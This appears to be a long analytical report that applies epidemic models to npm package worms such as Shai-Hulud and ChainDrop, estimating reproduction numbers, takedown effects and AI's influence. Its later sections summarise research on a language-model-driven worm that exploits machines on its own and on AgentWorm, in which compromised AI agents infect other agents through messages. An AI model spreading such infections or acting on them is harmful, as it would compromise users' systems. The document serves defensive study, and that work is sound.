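GitHub credits its own response for ending the first Shai-Hulud outbreak. It removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that matched known signs of the malware. The blocking resembles the content filtering that Moore and colleagues simulated, but GitHub had an advantage over internet providers because every copy of a package worm has to pass through the registry. GitHub wrote that the worm could have caused an endless stream of attacks without this response. That claim is counterfactual, and GitHub has a stake in it. Its account also doesn't give the times of the removals or the block, so the lull that Eriksen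 saw may have come before them.

Eriksen suspected that the time of day caused the lull. It fell overnight in North America, and he thought infections might pick up when people on the east coast started work. A package worm depends on installs, so a daily rhythm is plausible, much as Code Red's infections rose and fell with office hours in August 2001. But CI servers install packages at all hours, and the AntV burst needed no new installs because it came from one account. No one has published installs by hour for any of these outbreaks, so the effect is still a guess.

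Rate limits did less to contain Shai-Hulud than some accounts suggest. The web address that received the worm's stolen data stopped working, apparently because it had exceeded a usage limit. That may have kept credentials from the attackers. But the worm used npm tokens on the machines where it found them, so it could have kept spreading without the address.

The simplest explanation for the shortest bursts is that the worm ran out of packages its token could publish. The AntV burst lasted 39 minutes and Miasma's lasted 72 seconds, about as long as a script would take to work through a list. Those bursts could have ended without anyone intervening, so their lengths are weak evidence of how quickly defenders responded. The outbreak continues only if some of the worm's releases reach another publisher.

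npm did take one broad measure on the day of the AntV attack. It cancelled every token of a common type that could publish without two-factor authentication, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. This immunized many publishers at once, whether or not the worm had reached them, and broke some legitimate release workflows. Whether it ended the outbreak is uncertain because only the date is public, and the burst was over by 02:18. It also didn't protect npm for long. IronWorm, in June, obtained short-lived credentials from CI servers that used trusted publishing. ChainDrop, in August, again spread mainly with stolen npm tokens, and Microsoft found that it checked for ones that could bypass two-factor authentication. Maintainers had apparently created new tokens since May.

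The timing of ChainDrop's spread gives some support to the view that removals slowed the worm. It reached at least eight namespaces in the hour before npm began removing releases and at most six more in the following two hours and 40 minutes. But the slowdown could also mean that the worm had already reached most of the publishers who installed new releases that quickly. It reached the largest namespace, with 141 packages, after the removals began, so the number of affected packages kept rising steeply even as the worm reached new publishers more slowly.

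StepSecurity's count ends at 13:20, and the company wrote at 18:10 that the number of packages was still increasing. Socket's later total was only eight packages higher. If the two companies counted the same way, nearly all of the worm's spread through npm had happened by early afternoon.

Infected machines stayed active for longer. At 16:10, Unit 42 saw the first connection from an infected network to a server the attacker had just set up, and within about 19 hours it had seen traffic from four continents. Taking a release off the registry prevents new installs but doesn't clean infected machines or revoke the credentials on them. In SIR terms, a takedown mostly lowers the infection rate and leaves the removal rate unchanged.

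Revoking credentials was also riskier than usual in this outbreak. Marinho reported that the malware checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and ran a command of the attacker's choosing if it didn't. He advised disconnecting and cleaning an infected machine before revoking anything. Unit 42 found the installer for this check in its sample but no code that started it, while Microsoft found that the malware tried to install the check only under certain conditions. Either way, the warning probably made some victims slower to revoke their tokens, though nobody has measured the delay.

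### Outbreaks that go unnoticed

The ten outbreaks in the table are not a fair sample of package worms. An infection that takes over one obscure package and finds no publishing credentials there looks like ordinary password-stealing malware unless someone examines the code and sees that it could have spread. Researchers examined Tensorlake because its code came from a family they were already watching for, and the September releases because they contained a known file.

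Failing to recognize small outbreaks can badly distort the mean and median outbreak size. Nine of the ten outbreaks have a package count. If we count 187 packages for the first Shai-Hulud, 169 for the TanStack wave and 444 for ChainDrop, the mean is 218 and the median is 169. If there were also nine outbreaks that never got past their first package and that nobody recognized as worms, the mean would fall to 109 and the median to one.

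The same problem affects estimates of the reproduction number. If R is only slightly above 1, most introductions die out by chance, and the few that spread widely are the ones that get named. Fitting a model to those alone would overestimate R, even if every count were exact. The small outbreaks on record were also detected quickly, so it is hard to tell whether they failed because defenders acted fast or because the first victims could not pass the worm on.

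## Applying epidemic models to packages and publishers

An epidemic model needs a unit that can catch an infection and pass it on. Reports on the recent outbreaks count packages, versions, namespaces and repositories of stolen data, but most of these are traces of an infection. Before applying the SIR equations to a package worm, a modeler must choose the unit and define when it is susceptible, infected or removed.

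### What the terms mean for a package worm

The publishing identity is the best unit to model. A package can't be infected by a package it depends on, because its own contents stay the same until someone with publishing rights releases a new version. Modeling developers' machines would include those of people who have never published anything, where the worm would find no packages to infect.

A publishing identity is susceptible if its credentials are on a machine that will install an infected release and let the code read them. It is infected once the worm holds a working credential, and removed when its owner revokes that credential. Cleaning the machine is not enough, because other copies of the worm may still be able to use the credential. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop could post stolen GitHub tokens where other copies would find them.

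A model should count infected releases separately. Like a contaminated well, a release is dangerous from publication until the registry withdraws it, whatever happens to the credential that published it.

*Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) similarly adapts an epidemic model to ransomware. Its hosts include user identities and shared services as well as computers, because one privileged account can give an attacker access to many machines. The model adds an exposed state for a foothold that the attacker has not yet used to spread. For a package worm, this would be a credential that the malware has copied but not yet used to publish. The model also records detection separately from infection, since an infected machine can spread malware whether or not anyone has detected the infection.

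*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) expresses the chain of infection as logical rules. A malicious artifact compromises the host that runs it, the host compromises the build environments it runs, and those compromise the build tools they use. Anything a compromised tool generates is also malicious. In the paper's example, one malicious artifact leads to a compromised host, build environment and build tool, and to two more malicious artifacts. The rules give the possible paths but no rates, so they can't show how quickly or how often an infection spreads along them.

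The table shows how much of the translation has numbers behind it.

| Model term | For a package worm | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Population at risk | Publishing identities on machines that install new releases | Unknown; npm had 199,327 maintainer accounts in April 2018, but no count exists of those that install quickly |
| Links | Who can publish each package, and which publishers install it | Publishing accounts and dependencies are public; installs by particular people are not |
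| Infected units | Identities whose credentials the worm has used | Rough estimates from namespaces, such as 14 for ChainDrop |
| Infection rate | New identities that one infected identity infects per hour | No published measurement |
| Removal rate | How fast owners revoke stolen credentials | No published measurement; takedown times exist for some releases |
| Time between successive infections | Delay between an identity's infection and those it causes | Isolated cases, such as three minutes at the start of ChainDrop |

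The best-measured parts of these models are those that existed before any worm did, such as the links that Zimmermann and colleagues mapped. The rates are less well measured because they depend on what happened on victims' machines, which few victims have published.

### Why dependencies alone can't sustain a worm

A map of dependencies may not work as a ready-made network for these models. If the map has no loops, its largest eigenvalue, λ, is 0, and no infection rate is high enough to keep an infection going.

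The counting procedure for λ shows why. In the example from npm's manual, infected code travels from D to C, from C to A and B, and from B to A. Every package starts with the number 1, and in each round its number becomes the sum of its direct dependents' numbers. After one round, A, B, C and D have 0, 1, 2 and 1. After two rounds they have 0, 0, 1 and 2, and after three only D's number is above zero. After four rounds every number is zero, because the longest chain has only three links.

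*Acyclic Digraphs and Eigenvalues of (0,1)-Matrices* shows that a directed graph with n nodes has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and n − k equal to 0 exactly when its only loops are k nodes that link to themselves. When k = 0, this means all the eigenvalues are zero exactly when the graph has no loops.

Tran-Girard, Bulteau and David (2025), in *CARDS*, collected dependency graphs from many package managers and describe them as mostly acyclic, meaning free of loops. Their two npm graphs from October 2024, one for ordinary dependencies and one for development dependencies, average about 3 million packages and 19 million links. Both npm and Rust's registry have some loops, while R's has none. Tran-Girard and colleagues don't give the number of loops, and they ignored version ranges, so some loops may never occur in a real install.

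Other studies suggest that many loops are accidents or curiosities. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) found only a few loops in Rust, mostly from unnecessary dependencies or from fake packages for testing how dependencies work. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) found that loops in Java's main registry are concentrated in certain project families. One PyPI package that Mahon and colleagues examined depends on itself after 75 steps because its author used version requirements to encode the rules of Sudoku.

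Even these loops matter less than the eigenvalue suggests, because a dependency link delivers infected code without changing the package that receives it.

Even in a loop-free graph, an infected release of a hub package can reach a great many people, but those installs can't lead to further infected releases.

### How publishers close the loop

The worm can continue only if someone who installs an infected package can also publish, but that may not be enough. Suppose A, B, C and D have different maintainers, each of whom installs only what their own package needs. D's maintainer can infect the other three, C's can infect A's and B's, B's can infect A's, and A's can infect nobody. There are still no loops, so λ is still 0.

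Now suppose A is a testing tool that D's maintainer uses. Installing A also installs B and C, so D's maintainer can catch the worm from any of the other three packages. An outbreak that starts with any maintainer can now reach all four, and λ for the network of maintainers rises from 0 to about 2.1.

A shared maintainer has a similar effect. If one person publishes both A and D, and nobody uses A as a tool, λ is about 1.6. The infected D reaches the maintainers of B and C, and their infected packages then reach the shared maintainer again during work on A.

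This argument is an inference from the mathematics, and nobody has tested it on records from a package worm. But both kinds of loop are probably common in npm. Development tools, such as the code-checking tool that installed three of ChainDrop's infected packages, depend on many small packages, whose maintainers use development tools. The Rust study gives some evidence for the other kind. Its researchers found a few loops when they grouped packages by source code repository, and had to remove them. One heavily downloaded repository was part of so many loops that they cut every dependency on it. Grouping packages by publisher would probably create loops in the same way.

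Publishers who can infect one another, directly or through others, form a core like the one in the university email network. Work on human diseases suggests that whether an outbreak lasts depends on the core. *Estimates of the reproduction ratio from epidemic surveillance may be biased* (2023) divides linked communities into those that feed cases into the core, the core itself, and those that only receive cases from it. Only the core matters for sustained spread between communities. *Stability of Epidemic Models over Directed Graphs* (2014) simulates an epidemic on a small directed network. Infection stayed high in a core of 13 nodes and was lower in nodes farther downstream, and the four nodes that the core could not reach became healthy.

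Most npm users publish nothing, so they are downstream of the core and don't affect whether the worm continues. The size of the core is unknown. Researchers could roughly map it from public records by assuming that maintainers install everything their packages need, including development dependencies. The map would miss tools that maintainers use but don't list as dependencies.

The direction of links also affects the threshold. In *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013) generated networks with the same numbers of links per node but different shares of one-way links. The more one-way links a network had, the smaller λ was and the higher the threshold. A model that treated every dependency as a two-way contact would therefore overestimate how easily a package worm could sustain itself.

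### A model of developers and libraries

The published model closest to what is needed for a package worm simulates the effects of developers quitting. *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Schueller and Wachs, 2022) combines a network of Rust libraries as of 1 January 2022 with a record of everyone who had contributed code to them over the previous year. In the model, removing a developer makes each library they worked on more likely to fail, depending on their share of the contributions, and a failure can spread to the libraries that depend on it. The model treats maintainers and working dependencies as complements, because an active maintainer can't fully make up for a broken dependency.

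Schueller and Wachs found that only 59 different people were the most active developers of the 100 most downloaded libraries. They also ranked the 1,000 libraries with the most dependents by how much damage each could do to the rest. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with the number of transitive dependents and 0.56 with the number of direct ones. In their simulations, assigning extra developers to the riskiest libraries by this measure made the ecosystem more robust than assigning them to the most central or most popular ones.

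To represent a worm, the model would need a link from libraries back to developers. A broken library doesn't make the people who install it quit, so a cascade in the model runs only from developers to libraries and then to other libraries. An infected library can take over the developers who install it, and the cascade then starts again from each of them. Adding this link would also require different data, since many people who contribute code to a library can't publish it. Schueller and Wachs note that their method could be restricted to people with the right to merge changes, which would come closer to the group who can publish.

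Their ranking suggests that package reach will miss some of the publishers who matter most to a worm's spread, because reach doesn't measure who else maintains which packages.

### Push, pull and changing rates

The models of Code Red and Slammer describe push infections, in which an infected machine contacts others. In a pull infection, the victim makes the contact, for example by visiting a compromised website. Xu, Lu and Xu (2012), in *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks*, analysed a model that includes both. Let x_v(t) be the probability that machine v is infected at step t. In the letters of the SIR model, their equation is

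x_v(t+1) = [1 − (1 − α) Π(1 − β x_u(t))] (1 − x_v(t)) + (1 − γ) x_v(t)

The product Π runs over v's neighbours u. β is the chance that an infected neighbour infects v in one step, γ is the chance that an infected v is clean after one step, and α is the chance that v becomes infected through its own activity. The first term covers clean machines that become infected by either route, and the last covers infected machines that stay infected.

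If α is above zero, the infection never dies out. With no push infection (β = 0), the infected share settles at α/(α + γ). If each clean machine has a 1% chance per day of infecting itself and each infected one has a 20% chance per day of recovering, about 4.8% of machines are infected in the long run. Xu and colleagues argue that adjusting the parameters of a push-only model can't reproduce this, because such a model has no source of infection outside the network. They also corrected a claim by Chakrabarti and colleagues, pointing out that an infection below the threshold 1/λ is certain to die out, but one above it may die out too.

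A package worm combines features of push and pull infection. The victim makes the contact, as in a pull infection, but the infected releases come from earlier victims in the same network. The chance of infection through installing therefore rises as the worm publishes more infected releases, and falls toward zero as the registry withdraws them. A push-style model can represent this spread if its links run from each publisher to the other publishers who install that publisher's packages. The constant α then stands for introductions, meaning infected releases that attackers publish themselves. On this reading, package worms will keep appearing as long as attackers keep making introductions, even if every outbreak soon dies out. This too is an inference, because Xu and colleagues were writing about malicious websites.

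The author of a package worm can make it publish faster or pick popular packages, but can't make people install them more often.

The reproduction number of a package worm can then be written roughly as

R ≈ n × a × D × q

where n is the number of packages a victim can publish, a is the number of other publishers who install a typical one of them per hour, D is the number of hours that an infected release stays available, and q is the chance that an install gives the worm a working credential it did not already have. For example, with 10 packages, two installs per hour by other publishers, one hour of availability and a 5% chance of finding a credential, R is 1. If a slower takedown leaves the releases up for two hours, it is 2. These inputs are invented. Public records give some values of n and D, but nobody has published a or q. The formula also overstates R when the same publisher installs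 several of a victim's packages.

The early models' other assumptions are no more realistic. Uniform mixing fails because publishers differ so much. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that ChainDrop infected every other package its victim could publish. Flowerday and colleagues use formulas that assume uniform mixing within one part of a company's network, but warn that a few highly connected systems can largely determine the outcome.

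The SIR model's constant rates are also doubtful for package worms. In the model, an infected unit infects others at the same rate for as long as it is infectious. A worm may instead use a stolen token to publish everything it can within a minute or two, after which new infections depend on who installs the releases and when. Removal may also be slower for some packages. Semgrep's *Why Do Worms Work* (2026) separates the first compromise, usually of a prominent package, from later spread through smaller packages that fewer people watch and that defenders are slower to notice. Semgrep sells security tools and gives no removal times, but if it is right, the average removal rate falls as an outbreak spreads to smaller packages. The rates also change between waves, because attackers respond to new defences.

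### Why a growth curve doesn't give R

In the SIR model, an outbreak's early growth rate is r = β − γ. The average time T between a victim's infection and the infections that victim causes is 1/γ. Since R = β/γ, it follows that

R = 1 + rT

The growth rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate R. For example, an outbreak that doubles every hour has r = ln 2, or about 0.69 per hour. If T is 30 minutes, R is about 1.3, and defenders need to prevent only about a quarter of infections to stop the growth. If T is four hours, R is about 3.8, and defenders need to prevent almost three quarters. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured T for a package worm.

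The formula also assumes that some infections happen almost immediately and others much later. If every victim instead infected others exactly four hours after being infected, an outbreak doubling every hour would need an R of 16.

The few generation intervals on record are not enough to establish T. ChainDrop's first interval was three minutes, but the earliest infections in an outbreak are bound to have short intervals. A publisher who installs the release the next morning adds a long interval. The registry may remove the release before then, which prevents that later infection, so takedowns shorten the generation interval T as well as reducing the reproduction number R.

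Counting packages adds another error, because a worm can use one stolen token to release many packages at once. The table gives R, calculated with the formula, for the package and namespace curves from ChainDrop's first hour and for the one-hour example. All the values are illustrative.

| What doubles | Doubling time | R if T is 30 minutes | R if T is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example outbreak | 1 hour | 1.3 | 3.8 |
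| ChainDrop namespaces | 20 minutes | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| ChainDrop packages | 8 minutes | 3.6 | 22 |

The package curve gives a much higher R for the same outbreak only because some victims had many packages. Even the namespace figures may be too high. If every victim in that hour caught the worm from the attacker's own releases, no victim had yet infected another, and R for that hour was 0.

A growing curve of packages doesn't even show that R is above 1, as a growing curve normally would. The AntV burst came from a single account and would have looked the same whether or not the worm ever infected a second publisher.

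The same difficulty affects estimates of R for ransomware. Flowerday and colleagues suggest that responders divide the number of newly compromised machines in one interval by the number in the interval before. The interval should match the typical time between successive infections, and their working estimate is 30 to 120 minutes. In their example, 8 new machines in one hour and 12 in the next give an R of 1.5. If the same outbreak is growing steadily, a 30-minute interval gives about 1.2 and a two-hour interval gives 2.25. Flowerday and colleagues advise isolating more of the network if R stays above 1 for two intervals, so all three values lead to the same decision. They present the figure only as a guide to whether the outbreak is growing or shrinking.

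Their other figures for R are illustrative too. If R is assumed to start at 3, protecting 60% of a network lowers it to 1.2, and protecting 70% lowers it to 0.9. They describe WannaCry's R only as high, and they don't estimate R for any real ransomware incident. They also point out that R has no meaning for an attack that doesn't spread from one victim to the next. R also has no meaning for a burst from one npm account.

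### What a fitted model would need

As of early December 2026, no published epidemic model appears to have been fitted to a package worm. Such fits are rare for any malware. Chernikova and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most malware models had only theoretical support, and they named just one earlier study that had fitted a model to real recordings. *E-UDE* (2026) uses machine learning to model malware spread in general.

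Fitting one of the existing models to published package counts would not solve the problem. Chernikova and colleagues showed that if the size of the vulnerable population is unknown, it can't be estimated separately from the infection rate, even with perfect records of new infections. In their laboratory network, where the size was known, dividing their average infection rates by their average removal rates gives values of R between about 0.7 and 1.6 for 14 of the 15 recordings, with some below the threshold of 1 and some above it. For npm, the size of the vulnerable population, the times of infection and the removal rate are all missing.

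A useful record would have one line for each infected publisher, with the time of the install that infected them, the infected release they installed, the time the worm first published with their credentials, and the time they revoked those credentials. These records would show who infected whom, as contact tracing does in epidemiology. Registries record when each release came out and which account published it, and some victims know which install ran the malware. Nobody has published both kinds of data together for a whole outbreak.

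## What AI changes in the models

The SIR equations have no term for who or what wrote a worm, so AI can affect their results only by changing the quantities already in them. AI could raise the number of introductions by making malware easier to write. It could also produce a different version of the worm for each outbreak, which defenders would take longer to detect. A worm that used AI while it spread might have a higher infection rate. Defenders could also use AI to raise the removal rate.

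In the rough formula R ≈ n × a × D × q, slower detection raises D, the hours that an infected release stays available. A more capable worm raises q, the chance that an install gives it a new credential. The number of introductions matters a lot when R is below 1, although it isn't part of R.

### Many small outbreaks

If R is below 1, every outbreak dies out, but attackers can keep starting new ones. Each introduction is one infection. It causes R further infections on average, those cause R² more, and so on. The sum 1 + R + R² + … equals 1/(1 − R), so

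total infections = introductions / (1 − R)

With 100 introductions and R = 0.9, the total is 1,000 infections. With 1,000 introductions and R = 0.5, it is 2,000. The second worm causes more infections because it is introduced ten times as often, even though each introduction leads to two infections instead of ten.

| Introductions | R = 0.5 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.9 | R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
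| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Ten times as many introductions always means ten times as many infections, but the effect of raising R depends on how close it already is to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 11% to total infections, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles them.

Each infection here is an infected publishing identity, and the formula assumes the same average R for all of them, including the first. That is doubtful for package worms because attackers choose where to start. If the attacker's own release infects m publishers directly, and each infected publisher then infects R more on average, the total per introduction is 1 + m/(1 − R). With m = 10 and R = 0.5, that is 21 infections instead of 2. An attacker who starts from a popular library, as in the ChainDrop outbreak, can therefore do a lot of damage even if the worm spreads poorly afterward.

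The formula also works backwards, as R = 1 − introductions/total, which shows how much unnoticed failures matter. Say that ten known introductions led to 50 infected publishers. R would then seem to be 0.8. If another 90 introductions had each infected one publisher and gone unrecognized, the true figures would be 100 introductions and 140 infections, and R would be about 0.29. (These numbers are invented.)

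### Are introductions getting cheaper?

The evidence that anyone has used AI to write a package worm is thin. Unit 42 assessed "with moderate confidence" that an attacker used a language model to write a script in the first Shai-Hulud worm, because the script contained comments and emojis. Language models often write code that way, but so do some people. The assessment covers only that script, and Unit 42's conclusion leaves out the uncertainty, describing AI-generated content in the campaign as something it had observed. Even if the assessment is right, it doesn't show whether the attacker saved much time or could have written the script without the model.

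Attackers can also reuse a worm that someone else wrote. On 12 May 2026, the day after the TanStack attack, the full source code of Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in public GitHub repositories that are no longer online. The code included advice to future operators, though Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) cautions that it may not be identical to the malware that hit TanStack. Unit 42 (2026) found copycat activity soon afterward and traced Miasma, the June worm, to the released code.

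Outbreaks became only slightly more common after the release. If writing the malware had been the main obstacle, the increase should have been much larger. Of the ten outbreaks described earlier, four began before the 12 May release and six after it. Unit 42 lists another wave that began on 22 April, which makes five in the eight months before the release and six in the nearly seven months since. These numbers are too small to prove much, and some of the increase may come from researchers recognizing familiar code more easily. Still, they fit the idea that getting a first publishing identity is harder than writing the malware.

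AI might matter more for that step. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them, and their developers originally built them for authorized security testing. The NCSC, which described its observations in a blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), found that the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more exhaustively and cost little to run. But it added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

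Martin gives no count of incidents, and the account covers organizations in general, not package registries. It is relevant to package worms because the same tools could search for weak CI workflows or exposed publishing tokens. The NCSC's own example was a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an attacker can now find in minutes.

Three weeks earlier, the agency had sounded less certain that attacks were already rising. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Both reports can be right, because attackers may be using AI mainly against old weaknesses, such as lost keys, or for attacks they would otherwise have run by hand.

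AI may not stay limited to speeding up familiar attacks. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC was responding to two AI models solving the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw. Models that can break into systems without planted flaws would make it easier to introduce a worm into a package ecosystem, which better malware alone does not do.

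### Varied versions and detection time

Registries block uploads that match known malware. If AI made it easy to write a different worm for every introduction, signatures from one outbreak would not help registries catch the next one at its start. Infected releases would then stay available longer, which could push a worm over the epidemic threshold.

So far, attackers seem to have had little need to vary their malware. The malicious file in the September 2026 outbreak was identical to one from May, and npm's scan still missed it, even though an exact copy is easier to detect than an AI-written variant.

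Varying a worm's code also doesn't hide every sign of it. StepSecurity's monitoring detected ChainDrop from a surge in releases, which would have looked much the same whatever the code contained. The NCSC likewise found that attacks by AI agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might focus more on stealth.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

Earlier worms such as WannaCry exploited flaws that their creators had chosen in advance. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm that uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it encounters. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The model was openly available, dated from 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor.

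In an average run on a network of 33 machines, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of infection reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 divided by 31.3. The worm also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to exploit vulnerabilities that became public after the language model's training ended, with the help of published information about them.

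Conditions favoured the worm, since every machine had at least one planted vulnerability and none ran security software. In the main runs, all the copies also used a shared pool of processors to run the language model, so Guan and colleagues warn that their timings may be optimistic. But they deliberately left out features that would make the worm harder to detect. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from faulty code, so a better language model would probably fail less often.

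Infections grew roughly in a straight line at first and then slowed, whereas the logistic model predicts exponential early growth. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because the published curve is the mean of 15 runs, and the average of curves that take off at different times is flatter than the individual curves. Either way, 20 machines in a week is slow compared with ChainDrop, which reached an unrelated publisher three minutes after its first release.

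AI changes the number of machines one worm can infect more than it changes the cost of spreading. A worm that can exploit many different weaknesses has a larger vulnerable population, N, and patching a single flaw barely reduces N. Guan and colleagues argue that AI changes the economics of spread, because the worm runs on stolen processors and each new infection costs the attacker nothing, but they note that ordinary worms also spread at almost no cost per victim.

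A package worm gains much less from this ability because it doesn't need a flaw in each victim's machine. AI might help a worm find credentials that a fixed search misses, which would raise q. But the released Mini Shai-Hulud code already checks more than 1,000 places, according to Akamai, and someone who has never published anything has no publishing credential to find.

### A model of infection between AI agents

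In *AgentWorm*, the other paper on AI-driven worms, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) modelled a worm that infects AI agents, spreading among 40,000 copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents that exchange messages with people and with one another. They first ran 2,250 laboratory trials to find out how often an infected agent could infect another. The success rate averaged 63% and ranged from 40% to 84%, depending on the language model behind the agent.

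Their SIS epidemic model runs in cycles. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts five others, and 5% of infected agents recover because someone cleans them.

Zhang and colleagues give two ranges for R. The first, 2.0 to 4.2, is five contacts multiplied by the success rate, which gives the number of new infections one agent causes per cycle. The second, 21 to 32, is the infection rate divided by the removal rate. Only the second is a reproduction number in the sense of β/γ, because an agent stays infected for about 20 cycles and infects others throughout.

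For the most resistant language model, each infected agent causes 2.0 new infections per cycle, so the number of infected agents triples each cycle if nobody cleans them. This corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. A 5% chance of recovery per cycle corresponds to a removal rate of −ln 0.95, or 0.051. Dividing the growth rate by the removal rate gives a reproduction number of 21. Dividing 2.0 by 0.05 would instead give 40, so the reproduction number depends on how a modeler treats infections within a cycle.

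The table gives results from the same formulas for three success rates. The last column is the share of infected agents that people would have to clean each cycle to end the outbreak.

| Success rate | New infections per agent per cycle | R as β/γ, 5% cleanup | Long-run share infected, 5% cleanup | Long-run share infected, 50% cleanup | Cleanup needed to end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
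| 40% (most resistant model) | 2.0 | 21 | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| 63% (average) | 3.15 | 28 | 96% | 51% | 76% |
| 84% (least resistant model) | 4.2 | 32 | 97% | 58% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleanup alone cannot prevent a system-wide outbreak, but their model doesn't quite support this. They tested cleanup rates of 5% and 50%, but at the average success rate, cleaning 76% of infected agents per cycle would be enough. Whether defenders could do that depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the model doesn't specify in hours. It might be feasible if a cycle takes a week, but not if it takes a minute.

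The five contacts per cycle are also an assumption. With 5% cleanup, the number has little effect on whether the infection persists, because one contact every 12 cycles would sustain it. The number matters much more when defenders respond quickly. With 50% cleanup, the infection needs about 1.6 contacts per cycle to persist, and Zhang and colleagues found that it dies out with only one.

That last result depends on the order of events. Suppose 100 agents are infected and each makes one contact, which causes 63 new infections at the average success rate. If cleanup then reaches half of all 163, about 82 remain infected and the outbreak shrinks. If it reaches only half of the original 100, 113 remain infected and the outbreak grows.

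In the model, agents also meet new contacts at random, with no hubs or closed circles, so the fixed number could be too high or too low. The success rates come from a simplified test setting and allow up to three tries per agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that real channels are full of other messages, and that people might notice a suspicious request and step in.

A smaller inconsistency is that the paper puts near-total infection at about five cycles in one passage and seven to eight in another. At the fastest growth rate in the table, one infected agent becomes about 3,800 after five cycles, less than a tenth of the 40,000, so seven to eight cycles is the better figure.

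Neither paper measures spread through a package registry. The worm of Guan and colleagues attacks machines over a network without anyone having to install anything. The agents of Zhang and colleagues infect one another through a fixed number of contacts per cycle. One infection route in their trials ran through a marketplace for agent add-ons, which resembles a registry, but their epidemic model does not include installs or takedowns of infected releases. Neither paper gives a value for n, a, D or q.

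### What defenders gain

Defenders can use AI at several steps of their response, and they gain most by speeding up the slowest one. In the ChainDrop outbreak, StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the surge five minutes after the first infected release, and npm began removing releases 59 minutes later. Perfect detection would have saved at most five minutes, while a system that could withdraw suspicious releases without waiting for a person might have saved most of the hour. Speeding up the decision to act would therefore have reduced D, and with it R, far more than speeding up detection.

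Autonomous AI defences are still mostly a plan. Futurescot reports that the NCSC envisions AI agents that would detect and contain breaches at machine speed. Martin reports that David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The NCSC argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can gain a lot from AI but can't use it in the same way as attackers. One reason is probably that an attacker's agent can fail and try again with little consequence, while a defensive agent that wrongly withdrew a popular package could break thousands of builds.

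AI reviewers have also missed malware. Sonatype's *The Second Coming of Shai-Hulud* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini both classified infected packages from the November 2025 wave as safe. This is weak evidence about what AI review can do now, because Sonatype sells security tools and the models available a year later are much stronger.

The best-supported gain for defenders is finding weaknesses before attackers do. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, reports that the UK government uses advanced AI models to find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover. A project that used the same models to find and fix a weak CI workflow would prevent a worm from being introduced through it. AI could therefore lower or raise the number of introductions, depending on whether maintainers, many of them volunteers, check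 their projects as often as attackers do.

### More attempts or faster spread

The NCSC has consistently expected AI to make familiar kinds of attack faster and more common. It earlier forecast that AI would make parts of an intrusion more efficient, and so make threats more frequent and intense. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the NCSC's latest annual review, adds that AI probably won't change attackers' goals. By contrast, Guan and colleagues see a new class of threat, in which the worm adapts as it spreads.

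For package worms, the evidence so far favours the NCSC's view. The first Shai-Hulud worm and its successors spread quickly, with no sign that an AI model was making decisions during the outbreaks. Better malware would not have made publishers install new releases more often.

AI could still raise R in two ways. One comes from developers rather than attackers. Developers increasingly let AI coding agents install packages for them, and if those agents fetch new releases more often than people do, they raise a, the number of installs by other publishers per hour. This is plausible, but no published account of the outbreaks measures it.

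More attempts could also slow the defenders down. R is fixed in the formula for repeated introductions, but it actually depends on D, which depends on how quickly a limited number of people can investigate and remove releases. Suppose 1,000 introductions at R = 0.5 arrive within a short period, and the extra work keeps each infected release available 60% longer. R rises to 0.8, and the expected total rises from 2,000 infections to 5,000.

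## Detection, removal and waiting before installing

Once a registry removes an infected release, few people can still install it. Stopping a package worm is therefore a race to find and remove its releases before publishers install them, similar to the race in the quarantine simulations of Moore and colleagues. In the formula R ≈ n × a × D × q, faster detection and removal shorten D, the hours that an infected release stays available. Developers can also wait before installing new releases, in the hope that someone removes the infected ones first.

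### How accurate the detectors are

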